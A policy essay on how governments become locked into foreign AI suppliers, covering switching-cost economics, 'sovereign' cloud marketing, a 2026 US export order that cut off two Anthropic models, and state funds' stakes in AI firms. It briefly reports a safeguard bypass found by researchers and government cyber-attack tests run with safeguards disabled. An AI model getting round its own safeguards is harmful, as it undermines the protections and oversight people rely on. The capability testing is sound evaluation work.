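A government can ask two separate questions about a deal: whether the supplier or a foreign authority could read the government's records, and whether the government could keep the same model running, unchanged, if the supplier objected. OpenAI for Germany may do well on the first question but does badly on the second. Conversely, a ministry that runs an open-weight model on rented foreign servers exposes its data but can move the model to other servers whenever it wants.

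A customer can also have legal control over data without much practical control. Yew and colleagues describe a complaint that the privacy group noyb filed against Microsoft in 2024 over software in schools. Microsoft had argued that the school controlled the pupils' data and Microsoft only processed it, so the school was responsible for answering requests to see the data. Noyb said the school could not see enough of Microsoft's operations to answer them. A ministry that signs as the "controller" of its data could likewise end up with legal duties and too little information to carry them out.

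### How the cost of leaving grows

Most partnerships start cheaply, as those in Chile and Malta did. OpenAI also enters countries through schools. Its *Edu for Countries* lists first partners including Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia and the conference of Italian university rectors. In Estonia, ChatGPT Edu reached more than 30,000 students, teachers and researchers in its first year. At this stage a government could leave easily, because people use the chatbot alongside their old ways of working.

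Staff then build habits and skills around the product, and skills in one company's programming tools are harder to transfer to a rival's than general skills are. Yew and colleagues report that Nvidia has trained over 100,000 AI developers in India. They recommend that governments distinguish training in one vendor's products from training that applies to any vendor's. They compare Nvidia's training with that in the oil industry, where foreign firms taught local workers to operate particular machines and kept most of the engineering elsewhere.

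Changing suppliers becomes much more expensive once a government office connects the model to its records. SAP and OpenAI want to build AI agents into German offices' existing procedures, including records management and the analysis of administrative data. An agent is a program that uses a model to do a multi-step task, such as finding a file, checking it against the rules and drafting a decision. It needs database access, permissions, written instructions and a set of tests. An office that changes supplier has to rebuild some of these and test all of them, and may have to run both systems side by side during the switch.

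Even small technical choices can add to this work. When OpenAI introduced European data processing, software customers could select it only for new projects. Customers who wanted it for existing projects had to set up new ones, even though they were staying with the same company.

When the contract comes up for renewal, the supplier knows roughly how much trouble switching would cause the government. Most of the partnerships are too young to have reached this point, and governments have published few prices, so nobody can yet show that OpenAI or its rivals raise prices on captive ministries. The mechanism is familiar from older software, but lock-in has a limit, since some European agencies did drop standard products. Those that left before about 2020 tended to cite cost and lock-in, while those that left later more often cited sovereignty and geopolitical risk.

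### How much the supplier can extract

The most a supplier can extract before its customer leaves depends on how much better its product is and how much a move costs. Suppose the current supplier's product is worth *V* a year to the government and the best alternative is worth *W*, both before paying for them. The new contract runs for *T* years, and *S* is the switching cost, the one-off cost of moving. Over the whole contract, the current supplier charges *P* and the rival *R*. The government does better by staying as long as

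*VT* − *P* ≥ *WT* − *R* − *S*,

which means that the current supplier can charge more than its rival by at most

*P* − *R* = (*V* − *W*)*T* + *S*.

Suppose a government's current product is worth 100 million a year to it, a rival product is worth 90 million a year, the contract lasts three years and switching costs 45 million. The supplier can then charge up to 3 × 10 + 45 = 75 million more than the rival over the three years before the government gains by switching. If the government cuts the switching cost to 10 million, the limit falls to 40 million. These numbers and the variations below, which are also in millions over three years, are illustrative and ignore discounting.

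| Situation | *V* per year | *W* per year | *S* | Maximum extra charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better product, expensive move | 100 | 90 | 45 | 75 |
| Slightly better product, cheap move | 100 | 90 | 10 | 40 |
| Equal products, expensive move | 100 | 100 | 45 | 45 |
| Equal products, cheap move | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Slightly better product, sudden move with six months of no service | 100 | 90 | 90 | 120 |

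In the first situation, most of the supplier's power comes from the cost of moving, and only 30 of the 75 million comes from having the better product. A sudden cut-off does more damage than a planned change because, as in the last situation, the government goes without the alternative for half a year, which adds 45 million to the cost of moving.

The supplier will usually get less than the maximum. It may worry about its reputation with other governments, the customer can bargain, and a rival can offer to pay for the move. Some customers want to leave so much that they will accept a worse product, which in effect raises *W*.

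Competition for the original contract can also compensate the government in advance for a higher price at renewal. If several suppliers expect the winner to earn an extra 75 million at renewal, they may offer much of that sum at the start as free licences and training. The government might then pay a fair price overall. But the minister who benefits from the early discount may have left office by the renewal, and the discount doesn't make the government any less dependent on the supplier later.

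The supplier could ask for something other than money, such as the withdrawal of a proposed regulation. A government that would pay up to 75 million to avoid a move might agree, but it would have no reason to if it valued the regulation at more than 75 million, since leaving would then be cheaper. A supplier is therefore unlikely to win a large concession from a large state that depends on it for a chatbot or a permit system, unless officials badly overestimate the cost of leaving or the loss falls on a ministry that can block the regulation.

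### Sovereignty as a service

Grohmann and Costa Barbosa argue in *Sovereignty-as-a-service* (2025) that suppliers gain another kind of power by defining the sovereignty they sell. They studied the websites, blog posts and product descriptions for sovereignty programmes that Microsoft, Amazon and Google launched in 2022 and 2023, mainly for Europe. They asked how each company defined sovereignty, what regulation it was responding to and what it was selling.

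Amazon defined digital sovereignty as "having control over digital assets" and promised services that were "sovereign-by-design", a phrase it did not define. Microsoft presented sovereignty as keeping data under the customer's control and under local law, and offered Azure as the way to do this. Google offered an online tool that asked customers about their needs and then recommended Google Cloud services. Grohmann and Costa Barbosa conclude that these programmes turn sovereignty from a political community's power over technology companies into something the companies supply on their own terms.

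The two also claim that buying a "sovereign" cloud lets a government tell voters it has dealt with foreign control, which weakens the demand for regulation or public infrastructure that might actually reduce that control. They point to Brazil, where President Lula's government speaks of digital sovereignty while buying "sovereign" cloud services from Amazon. In an interview in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Grohmann traces the idea of digital sovereignty to the anti-imperialist economics of the 1970s and complains that today's version often leaves out who holds power and who benefits.

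The study is good evidence about how the three companies talk but much weaker evidence about what governments do, because it did not examine purchases and Brazil is a single example. Officials may understand that the label is marketing. The programmes studied are also older than OpenAI for Countries, which makes a more modest claim. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI argues that most countries cannot have a truly independent model and should aim for well-adapted access to an existing one.

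Defenders of these products reply that partial control is better than none. Kiril Evtimov, chief technology officer of the Emirati company G42, told the same panel as Kwon that relying on open-source models for particular purposes was "probably as sovereign as it will get". Stanford HAI agrees that the products meet real needs. They keep citizens' records in the country and, in some places, have given local developers their first access to powerful chips. Microsoft's customers can make their data unreadable to Microsoft by withdrawing their encryption keys.

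A ministry that holds its own encryption keys is harder to spy on. Holding the keys does less to protect continuity of service, because withdrawing a key locks Microsoft out but does not keep the model running. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services, and Stanford HAI treats such promises as an implicit admission that American law still applies to them.

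A government that pays for partial control also has less money for other options. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country can build its own capacity to run open-weight or licensed models for sensitive work for between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than ten million, and a team that can test and operate such systems costs tens of millions a year. These estimates are rough but far below the cost of competing at the frontier, where a single training run may cost over a billion dollars by 2027. A "sovereign" product that only relocates data may be worth buying, but a government that wants to be able to leave its supplier would do better to spend on a working alternative.

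### Competing suppliers and open-weight models

Several firms sell models of similar quality, and open-weight developers often catch up within months, so a government may depend on AI in general without depending on any one firm, much as it depends on electricity without depending on any one power station. A Google memo that leaked in 2023 argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage that would keep competitors out. If that is right, a ministry could fine OpenAI and then negotiate with Google for a replacement.

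The cost of a given level of AI performance falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach that level about every eight months. At that rate, the same performance needs about an eighth of the computing power after two years, even without better chips. A determined state can therefore always build or adapt something like last year's model, which is enough for translation, summaries and many routine checks.

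The gap between open and closed models depends on the task. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on cyber attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of finding ways to exploit flaws in web-browser software, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. In 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, running its own code on the target, while the best closed models managed it in about 20 of them.

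The institutes also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models in six or seven. The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see less difference. Skill at attacking networks is also a poor guide to how well a model handles permits or school records, and Woodward and Rogoyski think the best open models are now capable general-purpose systems. The objection that suppliers are interchangeable is therefore probably right about quality for most office work.

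Better alternatives reduce *V* − *W* in the formula but do not change the switching cost. If the products are equally good and moving costs 45 million, the current supplier can still charge 45 million extra. A ministry that has five good suppliers to choose from but has built its records system around one of them still depends on that one, at least until it has paid for the move.

A government may also lose all its alternatives at once. Stanford HAI points out that the strongest rivals to each big American supplier are also American, so switching from OpenAI to Google protects a government from OpenAI's decisions but not from those of the US government, which forced the worldwide withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Open-weight models offer better protection, but many of the best are Chinese, and there were reports in July that the US government might restrict access to them.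 Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others publicly defended open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied policymakers over the Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to download lawful copies and keep enough hardware to run them, which for the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 means a cluster of expensive chips.

Germany is building an alternative alongside OpenAI's service. *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026) describes Soofi S, an open model for German-language uses. Its weights and training data are public, and companies can run it on their own hardware. Its developers used up to 1,024 GPUs in a Deutsche Telekom data centre in Munich, part of an industrial cloud that Telekom launched with Nvidia. Soofi S could give German offices a fallback for routine work even if it is well behind OpenAI's best model, but they would have to build their agents to work with both.

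### When agents are doing the work

Agents could make the gap between models matter more, because small differences in reliability add up over a long task. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%, and one mistake ruins the task. Over 50 steps, the first model finishes correctly about 61% of the time and the second about 22%. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the difference. Still, the network test showed a similar pattern, with Kimi K3 getting about 60% as far as the leading models but finishing far less often.

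AI agents could also make it harder to switch suppliers. An office that uses a chatbot to draft letters can go back to writing them itself, but if agents have handled its permits for five years, the staff who knew how to do that work may have retired or moved on. When the American order cut off access to Anthropic's models, firms that had built them into their production work had to stop in the middle of tasks.

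AI agents that program well could make switching suppliers cheaper. They can rewrite database connections, adapt instructions written for one model to another, and run thousands of old cases through both models to compare the answers. A government can use agents this way only if it owns its instructions, test cases and logs and can export them in a usable format. If the supplier keeps these, the government has to reconstruct its own procedures before any agent can move them.

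The leading supplier's hold also depends on the kind of work. It is weak for short tasks that an official checks, such as summarizing a letter, because a cheaper or older model will often do. It is strongest where an agent works through many steps with little supervision, nobody on the staff can take over, and only one supplier's model passes the office's tests.

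## Who can cut off access

Three parties can cut off a government that relies on a foreign AI model. The developer can end the service, the chip maker can stop supplying the data centre, and the US government can order either to do so. A chip maker's refusal would take effect slowly, because installed chips keep running until they need replacing, but a developer can switch off a model on its own servers within hours. In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did this worldwide because of an order from the US government.

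### Weaponized interdependence

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term "weaponized interdependence" for a state's use of global networks to coerce others. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers gain most by joining the hubs that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States did both with SWIFT, the Belgian service that carries messages between banks. American officials searched its records for terrorist finance after 2001, and American pressure helped lead SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012.

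Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI, where the hub is a handful of models and the cloud services that run them. Washington had already used other American technology companies in this way. In her Financial Times article, Schaake cites the case of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after President Trump imposed sanctions in February 2025. In March, Ukrainian officials lost access to satellite images from the American company Maxar while the administration was pushing Ukraine towards peace talks. In both cases the pressure came from Washington, not from a dispute between the company and its customer.

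### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend against cyber attacks. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times (2026), which relays Bloomberg's account, he told the company it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

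The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers who bought Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud lost access too. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He acted after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. The seriousness of the flaw remains disputed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's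 lead official on AI, said the flaw made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration attack.

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable stayed restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

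Anthropic got the licence requirement lifted by agreeing to report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department can bring the requirement back if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to new models, and computing power to test them.

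The commitments add a little of the panopticon effect. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Anthropic has now promised to notify US officials when it finds significant patterns of misuse. A foreign ministry has no say in what Anthropic counts as significant, although the promise falls well short of handing over the ministry's prompts.

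### How an "is-informed" letter works

American export law covers technology as well as physical goods. An export sends an item out of the United States, a re-export moves it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within one foreign country. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country.

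The Commerce Department usually controls such transactions by publishing rules. It can also require a single company to get a licence for particular transactions by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect at once, with no public consultation. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

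Lawyers doubt that the department could use one against Anthropic in this way. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014. In these, the department treated remote use of software as outside export law if the user received no technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in named countries, but applied it to foreigners everywhere.

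In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had skipped a consultation that the statute requires. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Anthropic complied on the day the letter arrived, because a company facing criminal penalties cannot safely wait for a court to rule. A legally doubtful order can therefore deprive foreign governments of a model for weeks before a judge considers the order.

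### Would a local data centre have helped?

A country that ran Fable in a local data centre would probably have lost access to it too. The model's weights, the parameters that make it work, would have to be on the local servers, and Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology. A country hosting the weights could not argue that no technology had left the United States, as someone who only sends prompts to American servers can.

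American technology generally remains subject to American export rules after it goes abroad, and Lutnick's order covered re-exports and in-country transfers. If Anthropic had been running Fable in an Abu Dhabi data centre, it would have needed a licence to let an Emirati ministry keep using the model.

The host would have had a better argument if a local operator already lawfully held its own copy. Export rules govern transfers, and continuing to use a copy is arguably not a new transfer. Updates would still stop, and giving another ministry access might need a licence. The operator could disobey, but it would also risk losing American chips. The table applies this reading of the rules to four arrangements.

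| Arrangement | Would the June order have applied? | Could the model have kept running? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts go to servers in the United States | Yes as written, though on doubtful legal grounds | No |
| The developer runs the model in a local data centre | Yes, on firmer legal grounds | No |
| A local operator lawfully holds a copy of a closed model | To updates and new users, but arguably not to continued use | Possibly, without updates |
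| The government runs a published open-weight model | Probably not, since the rules exempt widely disseminated software | Yes |

Most partner governments are in one of the first two rows. OpenAI for Countries does not give them a copy of the weights, so a local data centre may make their service faster and keep their data in the country without protecting their access from an order like Lutnick's.

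### How Europe, Britain and India responded

Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said the shutdown highlighted Europe's need for technological sovereignty and that the Commission was still discussing the models with its allies. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called access to AI capabilities essential to the debate about national security, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which was relaying a Politico report. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

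India sought a promise of continued access. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in its IT ministry, attended a technology summit in Washington in late June, while Fable was still unavailable. He said American officials had told him that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added, "I think that was an assurance" (South Asian Herald, 2026). This is a weak guarantee, since nobody has published it as a binding commitment and the same administration had just cut off two models without warning.

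The Indian government also prepared to manage without Mythos. It sped up work on its own frontier models. Gupta (2026) reports in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* that it began testing critical software with other models, which Krishnan rated 60–70% as capable as Mythos. If that estimate is right, India lost perhaps a third of the best capability available for this task, which is a rough measure of its dependence on Mythos.

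Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the common European view that Washington used a "kill switch" against Europe. American users lost the models too, and officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw them for everyone. In his view, officials used export law, which happens to distinguish between Americans and foreigners, because it was the strongest tool immediately available. He still criticizes the order's secrecy and the failure to notify allies.

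Christakis is probably right about the motive, but his legal argument should worry foreign governments. If American law makes it easier to cut off foreigners than Americans, foreigners will be the first to lose access whenever a developer can tell the two apart. Anthropic could not tell them apart in June, but a developer that checks its customers' identities, or has a separate contract with each government, could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. Americans were also the first to regain access when Mythos returned.

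### Selective access

Washington or a developer can also delay or withhold a government's access to a new model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos only to a small group of companies and institutions, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, because it thought the model's ability to find software flaws made wider release too risky (Fortune, 2026). On 2 June, it announced about 150 more participants in over fifteen countries, in a notice copied in Robelk1's *Fable 5 is nothing besides expensive loops*.

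Britain's AI Security Institute was among the bodies that tested Fable's safeguards before its release. According to The Wire, India gained access to the early version of Mythos in June, joining a select group of countries. EU institutions had struggled to get access. India had to request access again when Mythos 5 replaced the early version.

India was still waiting for access in July. Gupta reports that Washington had kept its export restrictions on Mythos 5, whereas Anthropic says Washington lifted them on 30 June but that it was still coordinating with the government before restoring access to international partners. A developer may therefore be legally free to supply a foreign government and still wait for Washington's approval. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement on 26 June, when it released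 GPT-5.6 first to a short list of government-approved partners. The most capable models were still restricted in September, when Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Selective access is a milder form of pressure because the government keeps whatever it already has. It may hardly notice the difference in translation or permit processing. Lacking the best model matters more in cyber defence, where a ministry may overlook flaws that an attacker finds. But selective access is easier to use, since withholding a new model breaks no contract and requires no public order. A government hoping for approval may avoid offending Washington even if no one has threatened it.

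Clear criteria would limit this kind of pressure. Nikhil Narendran, an Indian technology lawyer, told Gupta that India should seek the treatment given to allies or a transparent set of rules rather than settle for "discretionary access." The Biden administration had published such rules in January 2025. They gave eighteen close allies preferential access and limited the computing power that most other countries could import. Allies outside the top group objected, and the Trump administration withdrew the rules in May 2025, before their main obligations took effect.

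### When the developer refuses

A developer can refuse a customer without an order from Washington. Its usage policies restrict what customers may do with its models, and it can decline to renew a contract for commercial reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, which makes a coding tool, after Cursor was bought by SpaceX, which also owns a rival AI developer. OpenAI proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, which gave Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare. A government with AI agents built into its records system could easily need longer.

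Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. After contract talks collapsed, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. But Anthropic was limiting how a customer could use its models, not threatening to withdraw them to block a law or a fine.

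No frontier developer is widely known to have threatened to cut off a partner government to stop it from regulating, though a private threat might leave no public trace. OpenAI came closest in May 2023, when Reuters reported that Sam Altman had said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Within days, he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. He was talking about leaving a market, and OpenAI for Countries did not yet exist.

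A developer has good reason not to threaten a cut-off. Suppose it faces a $100 million fine in a country where its remaining business is worth $30 million, and its business with other governments is worth $1 billion. Leaving would save it $70 million if it escaped the fine, but it would still lose overall if the cut-off drove away more than 7% of its other government business. Leaving may not cancel the fine, since the regulator could collect it from the company's remaining assets. The threat is more plausible if the country is small, the proposed rule is very costly, or the developer fears that larger countries will copy the rule.

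### Whom a cut-off would deter

Washington can make a stronger threat than a developer can, because it does not directly lose the customer's fees and can stop several American suppliers from serving the customer at once. A partner government therefore has more to fear from a quarrel with the United States than with OpenAI. It might hesitate to retaliate against American tariffs or to support a court case against American officials. Schaake emphasizes the danger that this would weaken the partner government as a check on Washington.

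A partner could still investigate OpenAI without risking a cut-off, unless it expected Washington to take the company's side. That worry is reasonable because American officials promote AI packages abroad through the Commerce Department's export programme and decide on chip licences for campuses in the Emirates. OpenAI could then benefit from the partner's fear without threatening anyone. If Washington and the company had fallen out, a fine might cause no diplomatic trouble. Anthropic had fallen out with Washington in June, when it was both on a Pentagon blacklist and under Commerce Department export controls, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

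The June order shows that Washington can cut off access to a model, but it is weak evidence that Washington will do so to coerce its partners, because Lutnick demanded nothing from foreign governments. The Khan and Ukraine cases come closer to coercion, since in each the administration wanted to change someone's behavior.

Using this power also makes it less effective. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says European and Asian customers began looking for less erratic suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says some countries may turn to Chinese AI. Gupta reports that Indian companies that switch models are unlikely to return quickly, because they would have to repeat their testing, training and certification.

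Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. A frontier model is harder to copy in one respect, because it goes out of date within months, while a navigation signal stays useful for decades. But a government that only wants to keep its offices running can use an older open-weight model, which weakens the threat of a cutoff more for routine services than for cyber defence.

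Washington's power also limits what a developer can offer a partner. OpenAI can promise a ministry uninterrupted service and pay compensation if it breaks that promise, but it cannot guarantee that the Commerce Department will let it keep supplying the model. From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic could not lawfully restore Fable to a foreign government without a licence, even if that government had done everything the company asked.

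## How a partner government acquires a stake in the firm

A government can lose money when an AI firm does badly even if it does not depend on the firm's products. If Singapore's ministries stopped using Anthropic's models, GIC, one of the country's sovereign wealth funds, would still own about 1% of the company. A government can reduce its dependence on a product by having another supplier ready, but this does not protect money it has invested in the firm's shares or in a power station for the firm's data centre.

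A stake can also restrain a government without any threat or complaint from the firm. Officials who propose a large fine may hear objections from colleagues whose fund or building project would lose money.

### Hirschman's influence effect

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade can change what people want from their own government. A state that can interrupt trade with a partner has influence over that partner, which Hirschman called the influence effect. He thought the effect was strongest when the partner gained a lot from the trade, would struggle to adjust to losing it, and had domestic groups that made their living from it.

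The first two conditions amount to dependence, and the third is closer to a stake. For example, farmers who sell mainly to one foreign country want their government to stay on good terms with it, and they will argue for this at home without prompting from that country.

Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany, which bought crops from south-eastern Europe, often paying more than the world price. By 1938, Germany bought over half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied less than 2% of Germany's imports. Ending the trade would have ruined many Bulgarian tobacco growers but barely inconvenienced Germany.

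The economist Barry Eichengreen credits Hirschman with inventing the field now called geoeconomics. He describes the influence effect as a dominant state's ability to arrange trade so that disruptions hurt its partners more than itself. That description fits the June order against Anthropic. Hirschman's point about domestic groups matters more for the co-optation argument, because such groups can sway a government even when nobody threatens a disruption.

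An AI firm most resembles 1930s Germany when it is the buyer, because the sellers earn their living from it. A company that rents a data centre to OpenAI or sells it electricity is in that position, while teachers are not, though they may like ChatGPT.

The 1930s offer mixed evidence on how far such interests decide policy. Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania joined Germany's side in the Second World War, but Yugoslavia and Greece, which also sold heavily to Germany, fought against it. The German army also gave all five countries reasons to cooperate that were unrelated to tobacco.

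### State funds' shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offer price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. By then, funds from Singapore, Abu Dhabi and Qatar had bought shares. Singapore's GIC had invested more than $4.5 billion since 2025 and owned about 1% of the company, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). The 1% figure comes from one unnamed person, but it fits the Bloomberg figure cited in Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’*, which values GIC's stake at about $15 billion at the offer price.

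MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024 to buy into AI, probably owns slightly more. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, reports that MGX describes itself as one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors and that the Abu Dhabi Investment Council also holds shares. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, puts MGX's unrealised gain at about $20 billion at the close of the first day's trading. That gain excludes what MGX paid for its shares, so its holding must have been worth more than $20 billion, or over 1.1% of Anthropic at that day's closing price.

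Darasha's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that Qatar's sovereign fund, QIA, joined Anthropic's funding rounds in September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. The size of QIA's holding is not public, but it is probably below 5%, because Anthropic did not have to name shareholders below that level in its prospectus. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, the only large shareholders Anthropic disclosed were Amazon, with about 14.7% after the listing, and Google's parent company Alphabet, with about 13.7%.

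Less is known about OpenAI's shareholders. The company has filed for a listing confidentially (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO, the latest in a stream of possible AI*), so it has not published a list of them. MGX owns a stake in OpenAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in early November, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, which cites Bloomberg. At that valuation, each 1% would be worth $12.5 billion. MGX also owns part of Stargate, the venture that builds OpenAI's American data centres, so it has a second reason to want OpenAI to grow.

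The third developer, xAI, has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. The Saudi Public Investment Fund (PIF) held 1.1% of SpaceX in August, worth $21.7 billion, according to the Russian magazine Профиль's *SpaceX раскрыла крупнейших инвесторов*. Only part of that stake's value depends on AI. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI division brought in $818 million of the company's $4.69 billion revenue and lost $2.47 billion, according to The Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control*. A rule that made xAI more expensive to run would therefore matter less to the Saudi fund than its 1.1% stake might suggest.

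| Fund | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI (through SpaceX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | Yes, size unknown | More than $20 billion, November 2026 | Yes, size unknown |
| QIA, Qatar | Not reported | Yes, size unknown; last reported purchase May 2026 | Yes, size unknown |
| PIF, Saudi Arabia | Not reported | Not reported | 1.1% of SpaceX, $21.7 billion, August 2026; the PIF-backed company Humain also invested in xAI |
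| GIC, Singapore | Not reported | About 1%, $15 billion, November 2026 | Not reported |

These holdings bring very little control. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a company belonging to Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust elects most of the board. All other voting shareholders split the remaining 49.9%, so a fund with 1% of the ordinary voting shares has about 0.5% of the votes. Spark Capital is the only venture firm known to have a seat on Anthropic's board, according to The Business Times, and no state fund has reported having one. At SpaceX, Musk kept 85.1% of the votes, according to the company's listing documents. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints its directors, and MGX's rights there are not public.

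A small shareholding with few votes gives a government a reason to want the firm to do well but almost no say in how it does so. This differs from Selznick's formal co-optation, which gives outsiders the appearance of power.

A state fund can give a developer more than money, as GIC has done for Anthropic. Chris Emanuel, who heads GIC's technology investments, wrote in a post quoted by Chong that the partnership had "grown well beyond the cheque". GIC helped Anthropic obtain infrastructure, introduced its managers to senior business leaders around the world and supported its expansion abroad. It has also invested in Ode, a company that helps businesses deploy Anthropic's technology, and intends to keep its shares.

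This is a documented case of a state body working for a developer's success, but GIC does not write or enforce Singapore's AI rules. The two roles are less separate in Abu Dhabi, where the chairman of MGX, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser. If he advised restricting Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, he would be acting against one of his own fund's investments. The second of the five steps, that the people who decide bear the loss, is therefore much more plausible in Abu Dhabi than in Singapore.

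### Jobs, power stations and people

Most partner governments have no fund that could buy 1% of a frontier developer, but they can still acquire a stake through what the firm builds, the people it hires and the companies it works with.

Promised jobs give a government something to lose before anyone has started work. OpenAI has told Singapore to expect more than 200 technical jobs. Ministers can announce these now, but would have to explain what happened if the lab never opened. The loss in employment would be smaller than the announced figure, since most of those engineers could find other work.

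No partner government appears to have published an estimate of the tax it expects from a frontier developer. Ireland's dealings with Apple show how strong the tax motive can be. In 2016, the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from the company. Ireland challenged the order in court, partly to stay attractive to other multinational companies, and lost in 2024.

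A power station creates a longer-lasting stake, because the owner cannot move it if the customer leaves. The size of the stake depends on what other buyers would pay for the electricity. If a station costs 1 billion and its output would be worth 700 million to other users, the state would lose 300 million if the original customer left. The Emirates, where state companies are investing in power for the Abu Dhabi campus, could probably sell much of that power elsewhere. A station at a remote site with weak grid connections would be riskier.

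An aluminium smelter nearly left New Zealand's government with a stranded power station, though no AI firm has yet done this to a government. The government built the Manapouri hydroelectric station to supply the smelter, which opened in 1971. When the smelter's owners considered closing it in 2013, the government paid them NZ$30 million to help keep it open. The government was about to sell shares in Meridian, the state power company that supplied the smelter, and a closure would probably have lowered their price.

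Ministers also stake their reputations on the deals they sign. Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, had to defend her OpenAI memorandum within days. A minister who has defended a deal would be embarrassed if a colleague opened an investigation into the company. Avoiding that embarrassment is only a plausible motive, since Lincolao may have defended the memorandum because she thought it was a good one.

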